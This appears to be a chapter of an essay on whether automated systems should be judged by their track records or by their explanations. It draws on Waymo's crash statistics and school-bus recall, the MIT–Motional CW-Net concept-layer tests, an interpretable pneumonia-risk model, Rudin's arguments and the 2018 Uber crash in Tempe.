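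The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Its researchers read the crash reports for 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each remaining crash to the police. They judged only 64 of Waymo's driverless crashes to be reportable. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that, over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

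The reduction in police-reportable crashes was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate, though the sample was small. Waymo's current data show 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco and 84% fewer in Austin. The two analyses don't contradict each other, because they cover different periods and different kinds of crash, but the size of the reported benefit depends on which one is cited.

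IIHS is more critical of the reporting system than of the cars. Companies have to report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate a crash rate for the others. David Harkey, the institute's president, said the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for automated vehicles with the mix for human drivers, which doesn't require mileage. Its results agree with Waymo's on intersections and single-vehicle crashes, but this method can't show whether crashes are rare.

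Another complaint is that the human benchmark includes drunk, exhausted and distracted drivers. They belong in it if the question is how a city's injuries would change if Waymo's cars replaced average driving. A sober, careful person deciding whether to take a taxi home may want a comparison with sober, careful drivers, but nobody records how many miles such people drive. Waymo therefore uses a model of an attentive driver. In January 2026, one of its cars hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. According to Waymo, as reported in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026), the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph. The company also said that an attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph, but this estimate rests entirely on its model.

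Waymo can also be compared with human ride-hail drivers. Using early data from San Francisco, *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) reports that Waymo's crash rate was lower than theirs, while the rate for Cruise, a rival that has since closed its robotaxi service, was much higher than theirs. Cruise also ran driverless taxis in San Francisco, so Waymo's good record doesn't carry over to driverless cars in general.

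### How many miles are enough?

Suppose a fleet has driven *n* miles without a death. Its true death rate, *r* per mile, may still be above zero, because the fleet may have been lucky. If deaths occur independently and at a constant rate, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*). The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *r* at which a record this clean would have had only a 5% chance:

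e^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *rn* = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and *r* ≈ 3/*n*.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock (2016) applied this to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation. They used an American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Setting 3/*n* equal to that rate gives *n* ≈ 275 million miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't prove the cars safe by test-driving them before putting them on sale.

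Waymo reached the required distance by selling rides. At the end of June it was less than 4 million miles short, about a week's driving. But the calculation assumes no deaths, and Waymo publishes no separate count of fatal crashes. It includes deaths under "serious injury or worse" and says it hasn't yet driven far enough for a statistically meaningful comparison of deaths alone. One death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two to nearly 580 million.

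A fleet safer than human drivers could also fail the test. One that killed people at half the human rate would have only a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death.

The figure of 275 million is only a rough guide. The national rate includes freeways and country roads, where Waymo has driven little or not at all. It also counts people killed, while Waymo counts vehicles involved. The unit affects the rate. For example, American drivers have about 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 vehicles crash per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Comparing a fleet's crashed vehicles per mile with the national number of crashes per mile would make the fleet look worse than it is.

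Measuring the rate of less severe crashes takes far fewer miles. By the same formula, about 800,000 miles without an injury crash would show that a fleet matches the human injury rate, and about 14 million miles without a serious crash would show the same for the serious rate. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) adds that a large difference between the fleet and human drivers shows up sooner than a small one. This is why Waymo's results for injuries are convincing even though its results for deaths are not. It seems reasonable to expect that a car that avoids nearly all serious crashes will avoid most fatal ones too. This inference would fail for a car that handled ordinary hazards well but had a rare fault at high speed.

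### New places and new software

Waymo's driving record covers only the conditions its cars have driven in. These fall within its operational design domain, the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the system may operate. Waymo's five cities get no appreciable snow, so the record contains almost no evidence about driving in it. Waymo's injury-crash rate is fairly steady across those cities, at between 0.52 and 0.86 per million miles, while the human rate is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. This is decent evidence that the software would handle another warm city, but not that it would handle winter in Boston.

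Waymo's cars can also meet new conditions in a familiar city. Lung and Carlson (2026) report in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that during a major power failure in San Francisco in December 2025, the traffic lights went out and Waymo's cars froze and blocked other traffic. The cars had driven in the city for years but had rarely faced such conditions.

Software updates weaken a driving record as evidence, just as they would weaken the AI surgeon's cure rate. Waymo pools the miles of all its software versions, arguing that dividing them would leave too few for each. Researchers have long done the same with emergency braking systems from different manufacturers. The pooled record can show how the fleet has affected road safety so far, but it is much weaker evidence about the latest version.

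One version of the software reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025, and a corrected version had replaced it everywhere by mid-November. At about 2 million miles a week, the earlier version drove roughly 17 million miles. Human drivers would be expected to have about 60 injury crashes over that distance, so a sharp rise in injuries would have shown up. But they would be expected to have only about 0.2 deaths, so two months of driving is too little to prove anything about a version's effect on deaths. Even at today's 4 million miles a week, Waymo would have to leave its software unchanged for 16 months to gather enough evidence.

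Waymo responds that it tests each version before release and supports the decision with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Passengers then have to trust this process as well as the mileage. It may well be a good process, but the September 2025 version had been through it and contained a fault.

### The school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and Georgia has a similar law. Atlanta's school district reported six cases between May and November 2025 in which Waymo cars drove past such buses, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). A local television station broadcast a video of a Waymo driving around a bus in September. NHTSA opened an investigation on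 17 October. Its form recording the investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists "Media Reports" under "Prompted By".

Austin's evidence was better, because the school district has had cameras on all its buses since 2016. The cameras recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars between 19 August and 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. In one of them, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road, according to the district's letter quoted in NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025).

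Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software has a feature that keeps the car from obstructing "priority vehicles", which include city buses and school buses. The version released in August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the road. Waymo sent out a correction between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall on 10 December, by which time all 3,067 recalled vehicles had the corrected software.

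This explanation doesn't cover every case, and several faults may have led to the same illegal act. Atlanta's cases began in May, months before the faulty version existed. Waymo connects 12 citations with the fault, fewer than the violations Austin alone recorded. *Waymo probed by National Transportation Safety Board over illegal school bus behavior* reports that Waymo gave another reason for the September case in Atlanta, that the car couldn't see the bus's stop sign or lights.

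Austin's school district complained that five violations in November came after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Those five are weak evidence that the update failed, because they happened by 14 November and some cars didn't have it until the 17th. Later violations are harder to explain this way. School Transportation News puts Austin's total at 24 by mid-January 2026, and Talk1370 reports another case on 25 March.

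*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes one violation that occurred after the recall, on 12 January. The Waymo car stopped for the bus, and its software sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus during the same stop.

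On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked. According to its summary, the agency had found that most of the reported incidents happened after the correction was complete. Most of the cases published by the Austin and Atlanta districts happened earlier, so NHTSA probably has reports that the two districts haven't published. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. That period includes the summer holidays. The NTSB's investigation, which began in January 2026, has not yet produced a final report.

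### How a good average can hide a repeated fault

None of these violations caused a collision, so they don't affect the crash rates in Waymo's data. Encounters with stopped school buses also make up a tiny part of the 2 million miles driven each week, so a fleet can handle them badly and still have an excellent average.

Human drivers illegally pass school buses too. When Waymo's count stood at 19, Austin's school district had mailed more than 6,700 citations since August 2025, according to NewsNation's *Waymo illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. That is about one in 350. Waymo did better than other drivers if its cars made up more than one in 350 of the vehicles that met those buses, and worse if they made up less. Waymo says it is better than human drivers around school buses. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked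 on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, gives a back-of-the-envelope estimate that it is perhaps ten times worse. Settling the matter would take a count of how often Waymo's cars met a stopped bus.

The fleet's violations differ from those of human drivers because the fleet repeats them. Koopman puts the share of ticketed drivers in Austin who get a second ticket at 2%. Those are thousands of separate drivers, each of whom can decide to be more careful. Waymo's cars share their faults, as the 500 hospitals with the same software would, and a ticket doesn't change how they drive until engineers change the code. "The Waymos were not learning", the assistant chief of the district's police told The Texas Tribune (2026). He added that Waymo had paid each ticket on time, so somebody at the company had received notice of each one.

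### Would an explanation have helped?

According to NHTSA's copy of the recall filing, Waymo's own monitoring detected an incident on 22 September that had led to no citation, and its engineers identified the cause in October while investigating a rise in such cases. But the cameras in Austin and the television station in Atlanta had already recorded violations by then. A view of the road and a clear rule about what a car must do there were enough to identify a violation without access to the software.

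If each car had produced a faithful explanation of every decision, the record for 22 September would have read something like "moving off because this car is blocking the bus". An engineer who read it would have known at once that something was wrong and roughly where to look. With only a record of movements, the engineer might have suspected the cameras or the software that recognises stop arms. A good explanation could plausibly have shortened the diagnosis by several weeks.

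Explanations would have been less helpful for detecting the fault. The cars meet thousands of school buses a week, and nobody would read thousands of explanations to find the few bad ones. A simple automatic check that flags any car moving past an extended stop arm would find the violations faster, without needing the car's reasons. Reading the design beforehand might not have revealed the fault either, because keeping out of a bus's way is a sensible rule, and the feature had existed for some time without causing this problem until another part of the software changed. A test with a simulated school bus had a better chance of catching the fault before release.

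Someone who would judge machines by results can therefore reply that the system worked. Cameras and journalists recorded the violations, a regulator asked questions, and Waymo corrected more than 3,000 cars within two months of the first case it links to the fault, before anybody was hurt. Nobody needed an explanation from a car. The reply is persuasive about how the fault was found, but it depends on luck. Most school districts may not have Austin's cameras, and Koopman notes that Atlanta relied on people who happened to be watching.

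The reply is less convincing about fixing the fault. The cameras could show that cars were still passing buses in January, but not that one of them had stopped correctly and then acted on a wrong answer from a person in Michigan. Investigators learned that from the recorded question and answer. Without this record, the case would have looked like another failure of the November software, and engineers might have spent weeks rewriting code to fix a person's mistake. A year after the correction, NHTSA still lists finding the cause of the later incidents as an aim of its inquiry.

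## A robotaxi that stopped for a cyclist its planner had ignored

Investigators could explain the school bus violation of January 2026 because the car had sent a person a question in plain words. Most decisions inside a driverless car are recorded only as numbers. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and at Motional, a company that develops robotaxis, have tried to explain those decisions in words. They inserted a layer of named concepts, such as "close to cyclist", into the network that chooses the car's path, and called the result the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net). *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) described a first version, and *Nature* published the final paper in September 2026.

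The team drove a Motional test car with CW-Net on a private track, with a safety driver at the wheel. In one test the car stopped for a cyclist every time. The planner, the part of the software that picks the path, had picked paths that led into the cyclist, and separate safety systems had stopped the car. The driver mistakenly assumed that the planner had taken the cyclist into account.

### How the planner chooses a path

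The planner starts from what the car's cameras and laser sensors have picked up, and then goes through three steps:

1. It generates a set of candidate trajectories, which are paths the car could follow from where it is. Some carry on, others slow down or stop.
2. A learned network gives each candidate a score.
3. The candidate with the highest score wins, and the car follows it.

The network turns the scene *x* and a candidate path *τ* into a long list of numbers *h*(*x*, *τ*), and its last layer turns that list into one score *s*(*x*, *τ*). An engineer can print the scores and see that stopping scored higher than carrying on, say 7.1 to 6.4. But the numbers in *h* have no labels, so the engineer can't tell from the printout whether the car stopped for a bus, a shadow or a cone.

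CW-Net keeps the earlier layers and replaces the last one. The new layer has one unit for each concept. Each unit reads *h* and produces a value *c* between 0 and 1 for how strongly its concept is present, and the new score depends on those values alone:

*s*(*x*, *τ*) = *g*(*c*₁, *c*₂, …, *c*ₖ)

Two candidate paths with the same concept values get the same score, however much their numbers in *h* differ. Suppose the car can either carry on or stop. The value for "approaching stopped vehicle" is 0.9 for carrying on and 0.1 for stopping, and the score falls as that value rises, so the car stops. If an engineer overwrites the 0.9 with 0.1, stopping loses its advantage and the car may well drive on.

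CW-Net therefore largely escapes Peters's complaint that add-on explanations have no effect on what a machine does.

According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the researchers used 130 million examples of driving scenes, each labelled with several concepts, to train each unit to detect the concept it is named after. They also trained CW-Net to copy the original planner's decisions, so that the car would drive as before.

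In tests by Kenny and colleagues, the planner with the concept layer chose the same trajectory as the original 94–95% of the time, and many of its other choices may have been nearly identical to the original's. But the explanations describe only the new planner. If Motional went back to the old network, engineers could not assume that it braked for the same reasons.

### Parked cars, a traffic cone and a cyclist

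In the first track test, the car kept stopping near a passenger pickup zone. *Autonomní auto podivně zabrzdilo u kuželu*, from the Czech outlet Centrum.cz, reports that the display showed a raised value for "close to another vehicle", so the driver repositioned the car relative to some parked cars. The value fell and the car drove on.

For this test, as Kenny and colleagues mention in a footnote, the concept layer ran alongside the original planner instead of inside it. The explanation was therefore post hoc, and the evidence for it comes from the driver's experiment. That experiment resembles darkening the strip of asphalt in the delivery robot's stored image, though moving a car also changes its view of everything else.

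In the second test, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. The researchers removed it, but the car still stopped, according to *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026). The display had been showing a high value for "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no such vehicle. Tomov, a Motional engineer who helped lead the study, attributes this to the planner's training data.

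Removing the cone showed that the driver was wrong, but it didn't indicate the real cause. Without the display, the team might have gone on to remove the other objects in view one by one.

In the third test, the car consistently stopped as it approached a cyclist, but the value for the cyclist concept stayed below 1% throughout. The driver noticed this and became more careful around the cyclist. When the researchers later analysed the runs, they found that the planner had chosen trajectories that would have ended in a collision. Rule-based systems separate from the learned planner had braked each time.

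Motional and MIT describe the fault differently. MIT News says the model wasn't properly configured to detect the cyclist. Tomov says the car detected the cyclist properly but the planner didn't base its decisions on that. Both can be true if other software in the car registered the cyclist and the planner didn't use that information. An engineer would want to know where the fault was, because detection and planning faults need different repairs.

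The researchers dropped a fourth case in which the car also stopped, because the cause turned out to be the trajectory generator in step 1. The scoring network can only choose among the paths it gets, so if the generator offers only paths that stop, the car will stop whatever the concept values are, and the scores can't explain why.

### What the cyclist test means for track records

Anyone judging this car by its results would have given it a perfect score with cyclists. As long as the backup works, a car whose planner brakes for cyclists looks the same from the outside as one whose planner never does, but the second car depends entirely on the backup. Suppose the backup misses one cyclist in 1,000. If the planner also misses one in 1,000, and the two fail independently, the car hits one cyclist in a million. If the planner misses all of them, the car hits one in 1,000. Measuring the second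 rate on a test track would take thousands of runs, so nobody could distinguish the two cars from a handful of successful stops.

A defender of testing could reply that the team didn't need named concepts to find this. A log of every time the backup braked would have shown that the planner was relying on it to brake for the cyclist. Engineers could also have run the scene in simulation with the backup switched off. Either would have taken less work than training a new layer on 130 million examples, and both need only ordinary debugging access. The reply seems right about the cyclist but works less well for the cone, because there the planner itself stopped the car and the log would have shown no backup braking.

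The tests used an earlier, experimental planner. Tomov says it performed competitively but had "notable gaps", so the cyclist test is poor evidence of how Motional's current cars treat cyclists. Using this planner also favoured CW-Net, since explanations are more useful when there are faults to find. All three cases were demonstrations on a track. They show that a CW-Net reading can help a driver find a hidden fault, but not how often it would do so in normal driving.

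### How faithful the explanations are

Eoin Kenny, the study's lead author, told MIT News that CW-Net is "causally faithful in how it makes decisions". Its concept values do produce the action, because the score has no other input, but the names given to those concepts may still be wrong.

Researchers usually measure this with precision and recall. Precision is the share of a unit's reports that are correct. Recall is the share of real cases that the unit reports. F1 combines them:

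F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when precision and recall are both high. In the 2024 version of the study, precision was 23% and F1 was 0.31. Roughly speaking, when a unit indicated that its concept was present, the labels matched less than one time in four. These figures are hard to reconcile with MIT News's statement that the large dataset lets CW-Net identify concepts accurately in a wide range of settings.

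A mislabelled unit still affects how the car drives. If the unit called "approaching stopped vehicle" actually responds to some pattern of light and kerb, then that pattern made the car brake, and "the car braked for a stopped vehicle" is false. The network's two training aims could make this worse, because a unit that drifts a little from its label may help the network copy the original planner's choices. The unit's value, a number between 0 and 1, can also carry information that its name doesn't suggest.

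The figure for bicycles is the most awkward because the F1 score for that concept was 0.00, which means that the unit made no correct detections in the evaluation, or almost none. A value below 1% near a cyclist was therefore to be expected, whether or not the original planner had been taking cyclists into account.

A weak unit might even cause the failure it appears to detect. If the earlier layers held information about the cyclist but no concept unit passed it on, the new score couldn't use it. Engineers could check by running the same scene through the original planner without the concept layer. Tomov attributes the fault to the experimental planner. The reading on the display was a good reason to analyze the trajectories, but it took that analysis to establish that the danger was real.

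The safety driver and the engineer can reasonably treat such a clue differently. If it misleads them, the driver loses a few seconds slowing down for a cyclist, but the engineer could lose months rebuilding a planner and leave the real fault in place.

Even when a concept is named correctly, the name doesn't explain why the concept became active. In the cone test, the engineers could see that "approaching stopped vehicle" was active, but not why an empty stretch of track had activated it. The layers before the concepts are still as opaque as before, and the rover in the nuclear store had the same limit.

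The list of concepts is fixed as well. If the car brakes for a drifting plastic bag and the list has no unit for loose objects, the braking has to come through some other unit, and the display will show that unit's name. The researchers could add concepts, which MIT News mentions as future work, but the surprising cases are likely to be ones for which nobody thought to add a concept.

### Whether people predicted the car better

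The study's title is a claim about human mental models, which a handful of track runs with a safety driver can't establish, so the researchers ran online studies. In the 2024 version, which had 120 participants, the average score was 5.46 with explanations and 3.37 without, a difference of 2.09 points. The effect size *d*, which is the difference divided by the spread of the scores, was 1.58, which is very large for a study of this kind. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 94% of the scores with explanations were higher than the average score without them.

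For the *Nature* version, people watched real driving situations from Las Vegas. MIT News reports that the explanations significantly improved their predictions of the car's behaviour. According to Centrum.cz, both experts and lay people took part, and the explanations helped most when the car's behaviour contradicted people's first guess.

These studies measured predictability, in the sense of what people expected of a car they watched on a screen. They didn't measure whether anybody would have braked sooner in a real car, or whether a driver would still be reading the display after three uneventful hours. The size of the effect must also depend on the scenes. Somebody who sees a car stop at a cone will expect it to drive on once the cone has gone. A display that reads "approaching stopped vehicle" nearly gives away the answer. When the car brakes for an obvious red light, there is little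 to correct.

### What the layer costs in driving

A concept layer would be hard to justify if it made the car drive worse. Tomov reports that CW-Net's driving capability differed from that of leading driving algorithms by less than 1%. Nobody has shown that a 1% worse score means 1% more injury crashes, but if it did, a fleet like Waymo's would have one extra injury crash in about 150 million miles, or roughly every nine months at its current mileage.

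That would be a small sacrifice for finding a planner that drives at cyclists. But a small average difference can hide a large one in a rare situation, as it did with the school buses. The 5–6% of decisions in which CW-Net chose a different path could be spread evenly over ordinary driving, or many of them could fall in a few difficult kinds of scene. A layer that copies a planner also copies its mistakes, and the experimental planner whose performance CW-Net matched ignored the cyclist in this test.

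### The pneumonia model that rated asthma as low-risk

An older case from medicine gives better evidence that reading a model can prevent harm. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, a 2015 paper by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes a project from the mid-1990s in which several institutions looked for ways to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals would use the predictions to admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients.

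Neural networks were the most accurate models. The researchers compared models by AUC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Random guessing scores 0.5. On one set of patients, the neural network scored 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple method that adds up weighted factors.

Another model consisted of rules that people could read. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent home the people who most needed intensive care.

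The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern. They knew ways to correct it, such as removing asthma patients from the training data, but they rejected the network because they didn't know what else it had learned. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for instance, might also get aggressive treatment and so look safer than they were. The project went ahead with logistic regression, which had made the same mistake about asthma, but in a single weight that anyone could change.

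Ordinary accuracy testing would not have caught this. The test patients had received the same kind of care as the training patients, so a model that rated asthma as low-risk would have scored better on them than a corrected one. A randomised trial could have exposed the error, but only after doctors had sent asthma patients home because the model rated them low-risk. This is the strongest reply to the view that a good test record is enough. The tests measured how well the model predicted deaths under existing care, but the hospital wanted to know what would happen if it changed that care.

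The same model can be right for one user and dangerous for another. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, notes that the unrepaired model is good for health insurers, who want to know how patients will fare with the care they normally get. Asthma patients do fare well with that care.

### Readable and accurate at once

Caruana and colleagues then tried to get the accuracy without the opacity. Their model has the form

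*g*(E[*y*]) = *β*₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

Here *y* is whether the patient dies, and the *x*s are facts about the patient, such as age or temperature. The model has a separate curve *f* for each fact, showing how much it raises or lowers the patient's risk score, and sums these effects. The last term does the same for selected pairs of facts, and people can view each pair's effect as a coloured map. The function *g* converts between the sum and a probability.

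The pneumonia data covered 14,199 patients, with 46 facts about each. The team also tried the method on a larger set of records to predict which patients would be readmitted to hospital within 30 days.

| Model (AUC) | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Curves only | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Curves and pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest (opaque) | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
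| Boosted trees (opaque) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The readable model with pairs scored highest on pneumonia and matched the best opaque model on readmission. The neural network from the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same pneumonia patients, so it would score about 0.86, close to the readable model. The readable model too had learned that asthma lowers the risk, but doctors could easily correct this by deleting or redrawing the asthma curve.

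According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a talk by Caruana, the researchers saw similar patterns for chest pain and heart disease only in the newer model's curves. People who read the 1990s rules had found one dangerous pattern but could not find these, because the rules contained nothing about chest pain or heart disease.

Reading a model also depends on what the reader knows. The asthma rule stood out because doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. A misleading rule about an obscure blood value might look sensible. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues only suspected that the curves for chest pain and chronic lung disease reflected earlier or more intensive care, and they wanted further investigation before anyone edited them. These curves were better clues than the reading near the cyclist, because each curve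 is an exact part of the calculation and doesn't depend on a doubtful label.

Calling 56 separate graphs "readable" is also generous, because nobody can keep them all in mind. But a doctor can look at them one at a time, or see which contributed most to a patient's score, and that is probably enough for most purposes.

### Rudin's case against the trade-off

Results like these raise a question that London's argument about medicine left open, whether readable systems have to be less accurate. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks they usually don't. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must trade off. She finds that complex and simple models often perform about equally well when the data are properly prepared and consist of meaningful items, such as age, income or number of previous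 arrests.

Part of Rudin's argument is that the usual way of comparing methods is unrealistic. Researchers run several methods on a fixed dataset and rank the scores. In practice, people look at the results, find errors in the data and try again, and a readable model makes those errors easier to see. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records dating back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the methods differed by at most 1%. Interpreting the results and correcting the data led to significant improvements, and the most accurate models in the end were simple ones.

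Her own method makes the exchange explicit. To find a good set of rules, it minimises

(share of training cases the model gets wrong) + *λ* × (number of rules)

With *λ* at 0.01, the method adds a rule only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. Anyone who sets *λ* above zero is therefore willing to give up some accuracy for fewer rules. In Rudin's experience, the loss in accuracy is often close to zero.

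Her best-known example is COMPAS, a program that US courts use to predict whether somebody will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 items of information. Rudin's alternative has three rules, which predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anybody with more than three. On data from Broward County in Florida, the two had similar rates of false positives and false negatives. The three rules also leave less room for typing errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

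COMPAS is weaker evidence against opaque learned networks than it looks. Rudin says that experts designed it by hand and that it would probably be readable if its owner published it, so it is a black box because it is secret, not because it is complex. Three rules can match COMPAS, but that doesn't show that three rules could match a large network. Better support comes from her more general finding that standard machine learning methods and readable ones predict repeat offences about equally well, across many definitions of the offence.

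Rudin also argues against post hoc explanations. If an explanation matched the model perfectly, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the reader can't tell when. Even perfect agreement on the answers wouldn't be enough, because two models can give the same answers for different reasons. ProPublica journalists approximated COMPAS with a formula that used race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data.

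CW-Net avoids much of this criticism because it uses no second model in normal operation. But Rudin would not call it fully transparent. She describes a spectrum from models that people can follow completely to models that designers have constrained only lightly, and a deep network that ends in a short list of named values is nearer the lightly constrained end.

She admits that readable models take work. A subject expert has to decide what counts as readable, and finding the best short model can be a very hard computing problem. Many organisations have no staff who can do this work. She thinks that for high-stakes decisions the effort costs less than a flawed model. Her argument is persuasive for courts and hospitals, where one model may affect thousands of people for years.

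### Where opaque models still lead

A much broader comparison partly supports Rudin. Researchers at the business school INSEAD and the University of Antwerp tested readable and opaque models on nearly 100 standard datasets, from pricing and bankruptcy to medical diagnosis. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?*, a readable model could replace an opaque one on almost 70% of them without losing accuracy. The loss of accuracy from using a readable model was small on most datasets but very large on a few.

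An average across datasets is therefore of little use to a company with one product. The company needs to know which group its problem belongs to. INSEAD Knowledge recommends building a simple model first as a benchmark and choosing an opaque one only if it does noticeably better.

Driving is probably among the tasks where requiring interpretability reduces accuracy. INSEAD Knowledge says an opaque model may sometimes be the only feasible option for tasks such as facial recognition, medical diagnosis from images, generative AI, and the vision systems of driverless cars. Rudin agrees that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, where "readable" is also much harder to define. She maintains that designers can still build in some kinds of interpretability without losing accuracy.

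Hinton's example of an answer that depends on 600,000 faint regularities helps explain why the two groups differ. In a table of criminal records, a few items such as age and previous arrests carry most of the useful information, and a short list of rules can capture them. In a camera image, the evidence for a cyclist is spread thinly over thousands of pixels. Rudin suggests that if a pattern is important enough to improve an opaque model's predictions, a readable model might find it too. That is plausible for one strong pattern, but much less so for hundreds of thousands of weak ones.

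Hidden shortcuts are also easy to miss in models that read images. Rudin describes a network for reading X-rays that responded to the word "portable" in some of the images. The word identifies the type of X-ray machine rather than anything about the patient's lungs or bones, so the network could lose accuracy in a hospital with different equipment. Its builders had no readable model, but they had access to the network and a reason to be suspicious, and they found the problem by examining what the network responded to.

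CW-Net is a compromise for tasks of this sort. The network still processes the scene in a way nobody can follow, but its final choice depends on named values. This gives an engineer a reliable explanation of the last step, though the explanation of what led to it remains doubtful.

The stronger of Rudin's two policy proposals would forbid companies to use an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable one performs equally well. A robotaxi company could easily comply, because nobody has a fully readable planner that matches a learned one in city traffic. The weaker proposal would require a company that introduces an opaque model to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. For robotaxis, that could mean publishing how the car drives with and without a concept layer, broken down by type of scene. If the difference were as small as Motional's figure, a company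 that left the layer out would have to say what it gained by doing so.

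## What investigators needed from the machine after the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

Motional's car stopped for the cyclist because separate safety systems braked when its planner didn't. The Uber test car that hit and killed Elaine Herzberg was driving with its factory-fitted emergency braking switched off. She was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. The car was a Volvo to which Uber had added experimental driving software, with an operator at the wheel to take over if the software failed.

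The National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash for twenty months. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs what the software did in the last seconds before impact, in steps as short as a tenth of a second.

### The last six seconds

Uber's software detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It then classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", predicted where the object would go, and planned the car's path accordingly. The predictions depended on the usual goal of that type of object (a vehicle in a lane normally continues along it) and on the object's tracking history, meaning the places where the software had already detected it.

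| Seconds before impact | Classification of Herzberg | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane next to the car's |
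| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the tracking history and treated Herzberg as a new object, so it never had a long enough record of her movement to predict that she was crossing. Classifying her correctly might not have been enough, because Uber's software did not assign pedestrians outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road. It could have predicted her path from her speed and direction if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one.

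At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around Herzberg. By 1.2 seconds, that was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but no alert sounded when it began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if doing so could prevent the collision entirely. Braking couldn't prevent it, so the software sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact and planned to slow down gradually. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

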